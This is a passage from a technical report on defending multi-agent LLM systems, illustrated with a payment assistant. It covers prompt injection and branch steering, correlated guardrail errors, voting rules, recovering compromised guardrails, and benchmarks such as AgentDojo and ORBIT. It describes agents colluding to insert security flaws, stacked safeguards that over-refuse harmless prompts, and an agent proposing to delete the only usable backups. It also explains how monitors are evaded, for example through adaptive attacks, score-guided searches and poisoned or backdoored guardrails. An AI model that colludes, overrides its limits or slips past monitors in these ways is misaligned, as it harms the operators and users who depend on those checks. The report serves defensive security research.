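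Flaws like these are hard to find because the interpreter handles a complicated language. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) recommends replacing CaMeL's restricted Python with a simpler language designed for security. Garby and colleagues built an interpreter with machine-checked proofs about how information flows through it. Their agent, Randori, completed 36 of 48 banking tasks with GPT-5.2, and across three models only two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. The proofs cover the interpreter and its treatment of labels, but not whether a company has chosen the right policy.

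### Policies that a model writes

Writing a separate policy for every task would take people too long, so developers may ask a model to translate a request into formal rules. Christodorescu and colleagues say the translation is correct only if the rules and the request lead to the same decision in every situation the system can reach. Nobody can check this completely because ordinary language is ambiguous. If the model can only narrow permissions set by code, a bad translation may block useful work or provide too little extra protection, but it cannot grant new permissions.

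Randori gives its model more freedom by letting it endorse untrusted data when it writes the plan, before it has read any outside content. The model can then complete tasks that would otherwise be impossible, such as paying a bill described in a file. Without endorsement, task completion fell from 75.0% to 62.5% with Qwen3.7-plus and from 64.6% to 54.2% with MiMo-v2.5. But both successful attacks involved a task that needed endorsement, in which the user had asked the agent to pay according to a file and the attacker had replaced the file's contents.

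Garby and colleagues argue that labels cannot solve this case. Code can block all payments that depend on the file or allow the file to determine the payment, but it cannot tell whether the file's contents are genuine. The same problem arises with an invoice from a new supplier when the company has no record of the supplier's account. Someone then needs evidence from another source before endorsing the account number.

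### Plans that outside data can steer

Even when an attacker cannot add a step to a plan, outside data may determine which existing step comes next. Suppose the plan sends urgent invoices for immediate payment and holds the others for review. An attacker can mark a fraudulent invoice "urgent" to avoid review, even though the agent follows its original plan exactly.

Agents that operate a computer through its screen need plans with many branches because what will appear there cannot be predicted. An attacker can use a fake button to make the agent follow a harmful branch that the plan already contains. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) demonstrates this attack and calls it branch steering.

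A very general plan gives the attacker still more choice. One of Garby and colleagues' banking tasks asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. CaMeL's privileged model wrote a program with a branch for each available tool, so an attacker who controlled the file could choose which tool to use. Two attacks succeeded this way with the policy checks off.

Limiting the permissions in each branch can reduce the damage. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) describes COBRA, which checks web requests and tool calls against permitted operations. COBRA still has difficulty checking important values that never appear in a request and the meaning of free text inside a valid request. If the agent enters a branch that the plan's author did not expect, permissions meant for another part of the task may also remain available. For the invoice, a simpler remedy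 is to remove the choice and require a review for every payment above a certain amount, whether or not the invoice is urgent.

### Work that fixed plans cannot do

The restrictions that stop attacks also prevent agents from adapting. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Willison, 2025), a summary of work by 11 researchers, describes this as a deliberate trade-off in which the designs gain security by preventing agents from solving arbitrary tasks. An ordinary agent that opens an invoice and finds a reference to a missing delivery note can look for the note, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its plan already includes that step.

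Peters-Gill and colleagues found that most failures on ordinary tasks came from committing to a plan before seeing the data. Sometimes an agent that could not find records for the requested dates returned records for other dates, and the parent agent treated them as correct. The plan had no step to check for the change.

CaMeL may reduce task completion less as models get better at planning. On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, the completion rate of separate CaMeL agents was on average 21.6 percentage points lower than that of agents without CaMeL, but 13.4 points lower for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered the rate by a further 3.2 points on average across all five models, and by 0.85 points for the strongest two. The researchers had to describe the format of every tool's output in advance, because the privileged model writes its plan before seeing any results.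 That is practical for a finance assistant that handles similar invoices every day, but much harder for an agent that works with unfamiliar websites.

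## Using several guardrails and recovering when one is compromised

When a check cannot be written in code, the company relies on a model's judgement, and any single model will sometimes be wrong or corrupted. The company can add a second guardrail, which helps most when the two miss different attacks.

### When a second guardrail helps

Suppose each of two guardrails misses a share *p* of attacks, and the system blocks a transfer if either of them objects. An attack then succeeds only if both miss it. If their misses have correlation *r*, the share of attacks that gets past both is

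*p*² + *r* · *p*(1 − *p*)

The first term is the share of attacks that two independent guardrails would both miss, and the second is the additional share missed because the guardrails make some of the same mistakes. With *p* = 5%, the pair misses 0.25% of attacks if *r* = 0 and about 2.6% if *r* = 0.5. At *r* = 1 it misses 5%, so the second guardrail adds no protection.

Two guardrails can have correlated errors even if they share no components, because some attacks are harder to spot than others. Suppose one attack in ten is well disguised, and each guardrail misses 41% of those but only 1% of the rest. Each then misses 5% overall. Even if their errors are independent within each group, about 1.7% of all attacks get past both guardrails, nearly seven times the 0.25% that full independence would give.

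Software engineers encountered this problem long before language models. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which different people wrote 27 programs from one specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Ghanem suggests measuring this effect by dividing the observed rate of joint failure by the product of the separate failure rates. A ratio of 1 means the failures are independent, and the two guardrails would have a ratio of about 6.8 on the well-disguised attacks.

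### Where shared errors come from

Guardrail models usually share more than a set of difficult cases. Ghanem lists six things that two AI components may share, including their training data, base model, vendor and prompts. Using different vendors removes only some of these overlaps, since two vendors may have trained their models on much the same public data. The table applies the list to two guardrails that both check payments.

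| What they share | How both could fail | What would separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | One backdoor or blind spot affects both | A model from another family |
| Training data | Both have learned to treat the same kind of fraud as normal | Examples from different sources |
| Prompt | Both apply the same badly worded policy | Policies that different people wrote |
| Input | Both read the same false statement in an invoice | Evidence that the attacker did not supply |

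A human reviewer can also lose independence. Ghanem notes that a clerk who reads the guardrail's verdict before looking at the invoice will tend to repeat the guardrail's errors.

The most extensive measurements come from general question answering. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when their developers and architectures differed. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend, which suggests that better models may not check each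 other more independently.

These percentages measure which wrong answer two models choose when both are wrong, so they are not values of *r*, which depends on how often both are wrong. A guardrail that can only allow or block has just one wrong answer in each case. But the results make it unsafe to assume that two models are independent just because they have different names.

### What happens when safeguards are stacked

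Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested the assumption on real safeguards. They put seven around Vicuna-7B, an older open model: a guard model with 8 billion parameters, two filters based on text statistics, two probes that read Vicuna's internal activity, a prompt that encouraged refusals, and a wrapper that compared Vicuna's answers across slightly altered copies of each request. An automated attacker then tried to obtain 100 kinds of harmful answer, adjusting its prompts to each safeguard.

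Excluding the guard model, which blocked nearly everything, the results for pairs of safeguards had correlations between 0.49 and 0.65. Two runs of the same attack against the unprotected model had a correlation of 0.62, so the safeguards seemed to fail together largely because some harmful answers were easier to obtain from this model than others, rather than because they shared a weakness. Controlling for how difficult each answer was to obtain removed 71% of the average correlation. The experiment therefore could not show which safeguards work well together.

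Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked four pairs of safeguards as working systems, and none of the pairs let through fewer attacks than its stronger member alone. A stack of six safeguards, without the guard model, let through 57.3% of attacks, compared with 64.7% for the best of the six alone. The rate predicted from separate measurements was lower, at 47.3%, partly because the attacker could adapt to the whole stack and partly because some safeguards changed the prompt or the answer that others had to judge.

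The combined defenses, including the guard model, let through 2.3% of attacks, while the guard model alone let through 3.0%, so almost all the protection came from that one layer. The guard was less effective against another attacking program, which rewrote its own requests after reading the model's replies. That program got past the guard 19% of the time with about a thirtieth of the search effort.

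Stacking also blocked much more legitimate work. The seven safeguards together refused 83% of harmless prompts, compared with 8% for the unprotected model. Testing each safeguard by itself would have predicted 60%, the share of harmless prompts that at least one of them refused. These prompts were deliberately close to the harmful ones, so the safeguards would probably refuse fewer ordinary prompts. The study covers single requests to two small models and no prompt injections against agents, so its percentages are a poor guide to how a payment guardrail would perform. Companies probably still need to attack and test the assembled system, because testing the parts separately can overestimate security and underestimate refusals.

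Other evidence is more favourable to layers. *An Inline Control Architecture for Language Models in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2026) describes a system that places several model judges behind a safety classifier. It reports that the judges caught injections that had evaded the earlier layers, and also reduced false alarms at settings that catch most attacks. These results come from a held-out test set, which is an easier test than an attacker who keeps adapting.

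### Choosing a voting rule

With three guardrails, the company also has to decide how many must flag a payment before the system blocks it. Suppose each one misses 5% of attacks and wrongly flags 2% of legitimate payments, and that their errors are independent. If one flag is enough to block a payment, an attack succeeds only when all three guardrails miss it, so 0.05³ = 0.0125% of attacks succeed. But a legitimate payment has to pass all three, so the system wrongly blocks 1 − 0.98³ = 5.9% of legitimate payments.

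Under a majority vote, an attack succeeds when at least two guardrails miss it:

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.73%

The same calculation gives a false alarm rate of 0.12%. For a company with 500 legitimate payments a day, the any-one rule would wrongly block about 29, and majority voting would wrongly block fewer than one.

The comparison changes if an attacker corrupts one of the three.

| State of the guardrails | Attacks missed, any one may block | Legitimate payments blocked, any one may block | Attacks missed, majority | Legitimate payments blocked, majority |
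|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three work | 0.0125% | 5.9% | 0.73% | 0.12% |
| One always approves | 0.25% | 4.0% | 9.75% | 0.04% |
| One always blocks | 0% | 100% | 0.25% | 4.0% |

If one guardrail always approves, a majority vote blocks an attack only when both of the others object. The vote then misses 9.75% of attacks, compared with 5% for a single working guardrail. The any-one rule holds up well against this corruption, so a thief gains most from corrupting a guardrail under majority voting. A saboteur gains most under the any-one rule, because one guardrail that always blocks stops every payment.

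The company can use different rules for different actions. Letting any one guardrail block a change of bank details makes sense because a wrong approval is expensive and such requests are rare. Majority voting may be enough for a routine payment to an account that a clerk has already confirmed.

All these figures assume that the guardrails err independently. If 1% of attacks exploit a weakness that all three share, the any-one rule misses at least 1% of attacks, 80 times the calculated rate. Majority voting can also discard correct judgements. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the vote often discarded it because the models that were wrong tended to choose the same answer.

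It is impossible to tell from the votes alone whether a lone answer to a legal question is right. A guardrail system has an advantage because the any-one rule lets it act on a single correct objection, but it will also act on every lone false alarm.

### What Byzantine fault tolerance guarantees

Distributed computing has a well-developed theory of groups with dishonest members. Byzantine fault tolerance lets a group of computers agree on a decision even if some of them fail in arbitrary ways, including by telling different lies to different members. In a network where messages may arrive late, a group of *n* computers can tolerate *f* faulty ones if

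*n* ≥ 3*f* + 1

The faulty computers might never reply, so the group must be able to act on *n* − *f* replies. Up to *f* of these may be false, because the missing replies could be from honest computers that are slow. That leaves at least *n* − 2*f* honest replies, which outnumber the false ones only if *n* is greater than 3*f*. With four computers and one fault, the group can act on three replies, at least two of which are honest. With three computers, it would have to act on two replies, one of which could be false.

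The payment guardrails can meet a weaker condition than this if trusted code at the enforcement point counts their votes and can wait for all of them. With three guardrails, a majority is then honest even if one is corrupt. The stricter condition matters when the guardrails must agree among themselves over an unreliable network.

However, agreement does not guarantee a good decision. He and Yu (2026), in *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, give the example of an agent that misunderstands a folder's name while trying to free disk space and proposes to delete a database's only usable backups. The command has a valid format and the agent has permission to run it, so a classical consensus protocol would carry out the deletion on every copy of the system.

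The theory also makes assumptions that guardrail models do not meet. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), classical methods require deterministic, verifiable behavior from each member and a fixed, known number of faults. A language model may give different answers to the same question, so an unusual answer does not prove that an attacker controls it. Hostile instructions can also spread during a run, increasing the number of faulty agents. If outsiders can add agents to the group, as Yang and colleagues point out, a limit on the share of malicious members offers little protection unless someone controls who may join.

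Shared weaknesses are the biggest problem. Under the formula, a group of 31 guardrails could tolerate ten faulty members. But as with SecMAS, one doctored invoice could mislead the whole group, especially if all 31 used the same base model. Adding copies raises the number of faults the formula permits but doesn't make the invoice less effective.

### Tests of diverse panels

He and Yu designed their system with this problem in mind. It sends each risky change to a panel of guardrail agents that differ in model family and in role, such as security auditor or database administrator. Each agent votes separately in an isolated environment with read-only data, and certain roles can veto the change. Unless there is better evidence, the system treats failures of guardrails from the same model family as highly or even perfectly correlated. Code checks the signed votes before the system carries out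 any risky change.

He and Yu tested a prototype on 500 invented scenarios involving databases, access rights and cloud infrastructure. A single guardrail agent approved 18.5% of unsafe changes, while the panel approved 0.3%. They report that the panel also did better than panels without model diversity. The median delay was between 1.45 and 4.12 seconds, depending on the risk, which would not be a problem for a supplier payment. However, He and Yu were testing their own design, and they excluded ambiguous scenarios, where disagreement between guardrails would matter most. Every member of the panel also has to read the proposed change and the evidence for it, so one injection can still reach them all.

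*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) instead gives more weight to agents whose answers seem more reliable, as judged by a measure of confidence. It reports good results even with 85.7% of the agents faulty, which would be six out of seven. No classical protocol could guarantee that against every possible fault, but the paper reports performance only against the faults in one set of experiments, so the result doesn't contradict the theory. An attacker who could make false answers look confident might do much more damage than those faults did.

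### The vaccination study

A group can also resist an attack if its ordinary members recognise and report hostile messages. In an early simulation of this idea, *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues, 2025) modelled a chemical research laboratory with seven agents. After the agents had begun their work, the attacker sent one of them a malicious instruction intended to cause an explosion. Agents could then pass the instruction on in their own words.

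The main defence was a "vaccine", a false memory that Peigné and colleagues placed in every agent before the start. In the passive version, the memory showed the agent refusing a malicious request. In the active version, it also showed the agent warning the other agents. The requests in these memories were unrelated to explosions. The researchers compared the vaccines with general safety instructions in the system prompt, which also came in passive and active versions.

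| Defence | Runs without an explosion | Harmless but unusual requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instructions | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active instructions | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

Each figure in the middle column comes from 180 runs, 36 for each of five OpenAI models. The improvement from 76.7% to 90.0% is unlikely to be due to chance, but the active vaccine's lead over the instructions could be. The vaccine's clearer advantage is that agents remained willing to carry out unusual but harmless requests, while written instructions made them much more suspicious.

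Results differed greatly between models, which the averages don't show. With the active vaccine, GPT-4o mini avoided the explosion in 86.1% of runs, up from 50.0%. GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 86.1% to 80.6%, which could be due to chance. All the models are now old, the study used 12 simple attack prompts in one simulated laboratory, and nobody tried to design an attack against the vaccine. Because every agent received the same kind of false memory, an attack that got around the vaccine in one agent might also work on the others.

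### Recovering from a compromised guardrail

No voting rule can repair a corrupted guardrail, so operators need a recovery plan. The order of the steps matters because an attacker may still be active during recovery.

**Detect.** Operators can compare the guardrails' verdicts, but this reveals some kinds of corruption much better than others. If two healthy guardrails each wrongly block 2% of legitimate payments, and their errors are independent, they disagree on about 3.9% of those payments. If poisoning makes one of them block 10%, disagreement rises to about 11.6%. If an attacker instead makes one approve everything, disagreement falls to 2%, so the pair agrees more often than a healthy pair would. Real fraud is too rare to expose the difference quickly. Operators can do better by submitting occasional fake frauds that the enforcement point will never pay. A healthy guardrail that misses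 5% of these, independently, would miss two in a row only once in 400 pairs. A backdoored guardrail could still pass this test if the fake frauds lacked its trigger.

Next, operators should **revoke the guardrail's signing key** and its access to tools and records. If they disconnected the guardrail first, an attacker who had copied the key could keep signing approvals from elsewhere. The enforcement point should also reject unused approvals that the guardrail has already signed.

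Operators then **isolate** the guardrail by stopping it from exchanging messages with other agents or writing to shared memory, and keep a copy of its state for investigators. *Taming "Zombie" Agents* (2026) describes a system that moves a compromised agent to standby, where it cannot influence the others, and may bring it back if circumstances change. This keeps useful agents available for solving problems together. But a guardrail that can release money should stay disconnected until operators have restored and tested it, even if circumstances change.

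Operators need to restore a compromised guardrail to a version with a trustworthy model, policy, settings and memory, and signed version records help them find one. The backup must predate the compromise. If the attacker planted a false note on 3 March and the company noticed on 20 March, a backup from 10 March would restore the note. When the date of the compromise is uncertain, operators have to choose an older backup and check anything the guardrail learned later before adding it back.

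Other agents may also hold traces of the attack. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* explains that an unsafe fragment in a half-finished task can mislead the same agent at its next decision or another agent that takes over the work. In the finance assistant, the orchestrator might still have a message saying that the supplier's new account is approved. Operators have to remove that message and correct the supplier's record, or the restored guardrail will receive the same false evidence. Before issuing new credentials, they also need to close the route the attacker used.

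Recovery should include a review of every approval the guardrail gave since the earliest plausible date of the compromise. If it approved 40 payments a day for 17 days, there are 680 to check. The most urgent are payments the bank can still recall and approvals that later decisions relied on, such as changes of bank details. Running the restored guardrail on the same evidence is a quick start, but it may repeat mistakes that the compromise didn't cause, so important cases need evidence from another source. The review should also look for wrongful refusals, since an honest supplier may still be waiting for money.

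**The company can reverse some of the damage.** It can correct its records, ask the bank to recall payments and replace exposed passwords, but it cannot make an outsider forget a customer's data. Yang and colleagues note that a defence meant to prevent harm has to act before the harm becomes irreversible. The company can gain time by holding the first payment to any new account for a day. If it discovers a compromise within that day, it will have delayed a payment rather than lost 4,200 euros.

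### When a guardrail is unavailable

During recovery or an ordinary outage, the system must either block unchecked actions ("fail closed") or allow them ("fail open"). MAS-Guard failed open in its tests, since an event could pass when the checks timed out.

If the guardrail goes down by accident, failing open may cost less than failing closed. With an expected fraud loss of 0.42 euros per payment, as in the earlier example, leaving 50 payments unchecked during an hour's outage would cost 21 euros on average, and delaying 50 suppliers might well cost more. But a thief who can overload the guardrail will submit a fraudulent invoice during the outage, and could take up to the daily limit of 20,000 euros. Failing open therefore rewards attackers for disabling the guardrail. Failing closed removes this reward but lets a saboteur stop the company's payments by overloading the guardrail.

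Computer security has moved towards default deny, which means refusing anything that nobody has explicitly permitted, and Schroeder de Witt and colleagues want designers of multi-agent systems to do the same. Whether agents should deny by default still depends on the action.

| Action while the guardrail is down | Response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Change a supplier's bank details | Block | Later payments rely on the change |
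| Pay an account for the first time | Hold for a clerk | The payment may be hard to recover |
| Pay a confirmed account a small amount | Allow within a strict total set in code | The possible loss is limited |
| Read an invoice without sending anything | Allow | The agent changes nothing outside the system |
| Freeze a suspicious payment | Allow | Waiting could make the harm permanent |

A backup guardrail can reduce the number of blocked actions if it doesn't rely on the same model provider, database or network as the first. If one provider hosts every guardrail, a single outage disables them all.

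When only one of several guardrails is missing, the system also needs a rule for counting its vote. Counting the missing vote as approval has the same effect as a corrupted guardrail that always approves. Under majority voting, the remaining two guardrails would then miss 9.75% of attacks. Counting it as an objection lowers this to 0.25% but wrongly blocks about 4% of legitimate payments. Under the any-one rule, however, ignoring the missing vote is better. Counting it as an objection would stop all payments, whereas ignoring it leaves two guardrails that together miss 0.25% of attacks.

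## Testing whether a guardrail withstands attack

The comparison of voting rules took each guardrail's error rates as given. A company has to measure those rates, and the results depend heavily on who attacks the guardrail and what they count.

### What to measure

A sound test of the payment guardrail reports five results.

| Result | How to measure it | What the company could miss without it |
|---|---|---|
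| Attack success rate | Share of attacks that send money to the wrong account | Fraud that gets through |
| False refusal rate | Share of genuine payments the guardrail blocks | Suppliers waiting for money |
| Legitimate work completed | Share of invoices the assistant pays correctly from start to finish | Tasks the agents abandon or get wrong after a block |
| Delay | Time added per payment, including at busy periods | Checks that time out |
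| Cost | Model calls and staff time per payment | Reviews that cost more than the fraud they prevent |

The company also needs these results without the guardrail, using the same agents, tasks and attacks. If 3% of attacks succeed with the guardrail and 30% succeed without it, the guardrail stops nine in ten of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, but if the rate is 3% in both cases, it stops none of them.

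Some of the attacks should target the guardrail itself, by trying to mislead it, corrupt what it learns, overload it or make it refuse legitimate requests. The SED experiment by Noor and Jiang is a good model because they counted repeat attacks, legitimate requests of the affected kind and unrelated tasks separately. The poisoned SED would have looked perfect if they had measured only attack success.

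Noor and Jiang also avoided a shortcut in SED's released test software, which uses the benchmark's answer key to decide which episodes SED should learn from. A company would have no such key, and testing with it can make a guardrail look better than it is, so they let SED's judge decide.

### AgentDojo

Many of the prompt injection tests in earlier sections used *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark with four simulated settings: an office with email and calendars, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank. It has 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals, and pairs every task with every goal in the same setting. This gives 629 security cases, including 144 from the bank's 16 tasks and nine goals. The benchmark has since grown to over 900 cases, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

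In one banking task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file. The test software puts hostile text in the file, the agent reads it, and the agent's tool calls change the simulated accounts. Ordinary code then checks separately whether the agent paid the bill and whether it did what the attacker wanted. Debenedetti and colleagues did not use a model to score the results because an injection that misled the agent might also mislead the scorer.

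The test software reports three measures: the share of tasks completed with no attack, the share completed under attack without harmful side effects, and the share of cases in which the attacker's goal is met. It can also give the agent the attacker's goal as an ordinary request. If the agent fails at that, a low attack success rate may reflect the agent's lack of skill rather than its resistance to the attack.

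Researchers can add a guardrail to this set-up. *StepGuard* (2026), for example, places a guard model before each tool call and measures both attack success and completed work. Measuring completed work matters because a guardrail can reduce it. In *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a GPT-4o agent under attack completed 60.9% of tasks without a defence and 32.0% with an early injection detector. In the original AgentDojo tests, a detector of this kind ended the whole task whenever it flagged something, so every false alarm stopped the agent from finishing a task.

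The automatic checks also have faults. In some cases the hostile text overwrote information the agent needed, such as the bill it had to pay, so the agent could not have completed the task under any defence. Noor and Jiang left out two tasks because the checkers for those tasks gave unstable results. Scoring each case as a success or failure also hides partial harm. One attacker goal was to book an expensive hotel and email out the user's personal details. The agent often did one of the two, but the attack's official success rate was zero.

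AgentDojo runs one agent on one task at a time, so it leaves out messages between agents, collusion, and attacks stored in memory that take effect in a later task, unless researchers extend it. Peters-Gill and colleagues, for example, divided its tools among several agents. Its standard attacks target the working agent, not the guardrail.

It also reveals little about how a guardrail handles outside instructions that an agent should follow. An invoice may include a request to quote a reference number, and a guardrail that blocks every such request would stop ordinary payments. *StepGuard* uses a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, which includes helpful third-party instructions for this reason.

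### ORBIT

*ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, September 2026) introduced a framework for testing multi-agent systems. Researchers can change the attack, the defence or the way the agents communicate while keeping everything else the same. In the most informative experiment, several GPT-5.4 agents had to repair different faults in one software project.

In the compromised-agent condition, one agent did its assigned repair but also tried to insert a security weakness. In the collusion condition, two agents each contributed a change that was harmless alone, and the two changes together created the weakness. Hagag and colleagues compared four defences:

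- **System prompt:** a security warning in each agent's instructions.
- **Monitor:** a smaller model, GPT-5 Nano, that scores each message or tool call in isolation from 0 to 1 for suspicion and blocks anything at or above 0.5.
- **Guardian:** the same kind of judge, but with the history of the agent it is checking.
- **Dual-LLM:** a version of the two-model design described earlier, in which the quarantined model summarises what tools return.

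| Defence | Attack success, one compromised agent | Attack success, colluding agents | Faults repaired, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 30% | 55.5% |
| System prompt | 64% | 40% | 62.5% |
| Monitor | 12% | 30% | 52.0% |
| Guardian | 12% | 34% | 57.5% |
| Dual-LLM | 48% | 24% | 46.5% |

The monitor and the guardian each cut the compromised agent's success rate by 60 percentage points but gave no measurable protection against collusion. The collusion result fits the earlier argument about harm split among agents.

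With only 50 runs per condition, the confidence interval for the monitor's effect on collusion is wide, from a 14-point reduction to a 14-point increase. The guardian received only one agent's history at a time, so the experiment does not show that a check on the whole run would fail. The judges' published instructions list what to block from compromised agents, but the list does not include collusion.

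The monitor wrongly blocked at least one action in 14 of 50 harmless tasks, but the agents usually found another way. The share of faults they repaired fell by only 3.5 points, which could be chance. Raising the monitor's threshold to 0.9 cut the number of false blocks from 27 to three, but attack success rose from 12% to 30%. Hagag and colleagues write that this gives up most of the security gain, but by their own figures the monitor kept 42 points of its 60-point reduction in attack success.

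Only the dual-LLM defence clearly reduced the amount of work done, by about nine points, because its summaries left out information the agents needed.

Results in other settings varied. With no defence, 11.2% of attempts to have agents write malware succeeded. Three of the defences stopped all 160 attempts, while the dual-LLM design made no significant difference. In a browser test with the model Qwen3-235B, all four defences cut the success rate of harmful requests from 36% to between 7% and 10%, but different models scored the undefended and defended runs, which may account for part of the drop. In a scheduling task, colluding agents gained nothing even without a defence, so no defence could show a benefit.

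ORBIT also measures how far an attack spreads. A judge gives each agent 0 if it refused to help the attack, 0.5 if it planned harmful steps and 1 if it carried them out, and the average is the propagation depth. If one of four agents carries out the attack, another plans it and two refuse, the depth is 1.5 / 4 = 0.375. HARP's measure depends instead on how much each agent's output differs from its output in a normal run.

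In some scheduling runs with newer models, the monitor was so slow that the agents got only about 40% of their turns before time ran out. Hagag and colleagues excluded those runs, which is reasonable for comparing protection, but a company choosing a guardrail needs to know about the lost turns. Hagag and colleagues also report that 50 coding runs with the monitor took 2.5 hours and cost about 41 dollars.

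ORBIT supports prompt injection, but the published comparison leaves it out. A language model scored most of the runs and agreed with a human grader on 91 of 100 samples. None of the built-in attacks targets the monitor or the guardian, and all of them use fixed templates, which Hagag and colleagues say probably makes the defences look more effective than they are.

### Fixed attacks and adaptive attackers

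Testing a guardrail on a fixed set of attacks measures its average performance against existing attacks, but an attacker can choose whichever works best. Suppose a set contains equal numbers of four kinds of attack, three of which succeed 2% of the time and one 34%. The average success rate is 10%, but an attacker who finds the most effective kind will succeed 34% of the time, and a new kind might do better still.

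Developers can also unintentionally fit a guardrail to a public test. If the same attacks appear in every evaluation, a guardrail may learn to recognise their wording but miss the same harmful request phrased differently. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) found that all five benchmarks it compared used ready-made attacks not designed for the particular tasks. Debenedetti and colleagues had warned against this in 2024 and intended others to add new attacks to their AgentDojo framework.

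In an adaptive test, the testers watch how the defence responds, revise their attacks, and then try the final versions on tasks they did not use during development. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, did this on AgentDojo with the UK AI Security Institute. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports that the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time and the strongest new one 81%. Testing with only the existing attacks would have badly underestimated how vulnerable the agent was. The agent ran on a Claude model from October 2024, so neither figure describes current systems.

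Dedicated defences have the same problem. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) found across ten defences and five models that fixed benchmarks often significantly overestimate protection. Protection may also weaken over longer interactions. *AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that defences designed for a single exchange do not reliably stop attacks spread over many.

Attackers can also try again. CAISI tried five attack goals 25 times each, and the average success rate rose from 57% on one attempt to 80% over all 25. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance, at least one of the 25 would almost certainly succeed, so some goals must have been much harder to achieve than others. The goals also differed in seriousness, from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. Tests of a payment guardrail should therefore report results for changes of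 bank details separately from results for small routine payments.

Large competitions bring in many attackers with different ideas. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes one in which over 400 people made more than 250,000 attack attempts against 13 models, and every model failed at least once. Attacks that worked on the more resistant models often worked on the weaker ones too, but not the other way round. Attacks that defeated an old guardrail may therefore be a poor test of a stronger replacement.

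The result of an adaptive test depends on the attacker's effort, so results are harder to compare across studies. Testers should report how many attempts they made, what they knew about the guardrail and whether they saw its scores or only its verdicts. Kanwat's retrained guard, for example, resisted most of the attack types left out of its training but not a search that used its score. Even a thorough test gives only a lower limit on what attackers can do, since a better attacker may find something the testers missed. Adaptive testing also costs more. At ORBIT's prices, revising an attack 100 times and repeating the 50 runs each time would cost about $4,100.

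### What zero successes can show

The original injection failed in all 60 attempts against the poisoned SED, but that does not establish a success rate of zero. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated experiments. For zero successes in *n* independent trials, the upper end of the Wilson interval, a standard choice for proportions, is

*z*² / (*n* + *z*²)

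where *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence. With 60 trials this is 3.84 / 63.84, or about 6%. So if one attack in 20 really succeeded, a run of 60 failures would not be very surprising. Other methods give slightly different limits, and a one-sided exact calculation gives about 5%.

The upper limit on the attack success rate falls slowly as the sample grows. Hagag and colleagues had no successes in 160 malware attempts, which is still consistent with a success rate of up to 2.3%. Testers would need 381 attempts without a success to bring the limit below 1%, and 3,838 to bring it below 0.1%.

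These figures assume independent trials, but the 60 attempts repeated one injection in six places. If the repetitions behaved almost identically, the evidence would be closer to six trials than to 60, and zero in six is compatible with a rate as high as 39%. The effective number of trials is probably between six and 60, because the models' answers varied even at the setting meant to minimise randomness. Intervals of this kind apply only to the attacks tested, however many trials there are.

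### Why most alerts can be false

A guardrail with low error rates can still produce mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 actions, of which 100 are malicious. If the guardrail detects 95% of the malicious actions and wrongly flags 2% of the legitimate ones, it raises 95 correct alarms and 1,998 false ones.

| | Actions | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 100 | 95 |
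| Legitimate | 99,900 | 1,998 |
| Total | 100,000 | 2,093 |

Only 95 of the 2,093 alerts are real, or 4.5%. In general, if a share *π* of actions is malicious, the detection rate is *d* and the false alarm rate is *f*, the share of alerts that are real is

*πd* / (*πd* + (1 − *π*)*f*)

In a test where half the actions were malicious, about 98% of the same guardrail's alerts would be real. Benchmarks need many attacks to measure detection, so companies should recalculate this share for their own traffic.

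If a person spends two minutes reviewing each alert, the company needs about 70 hours of work to find 95 attacks. Reviewers who see 21 false alarms for every real attack have little reason to read the next alert carefully. Nguyen and colleagues call this approval fatigue and expect it to be worse in multi-agent systems, where an operation that needed one approval may need five, one for each agent. They also warn that attackers could time a dangerous request for a busy period.

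Inattentive reviewers can let through most of the attacks that the guardrail flags. If tired reviewers did no better than Anthropic's paid testers, who refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, they would stop about 13 of the 95 attacks that the guardrail had correctly flagged. The combined system would then stop 13% of all attacks, despite the guardrail's 95% detection rate.

Catching more attacks would hardly help, because even if the guardrail caught all 100, fewer than 5% of its alerts would be real. For half of them to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.1%. The company could instead send fewer alerts to people, for example by having code settle cases where the account matches the one on file, or by letting agents try another route after a block, as in ORBIT. A test of the whole system should include the reviewers and occasional simulated frauds, to measure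 how many attacks the reviewers stop.

### Coverage in security frameworks

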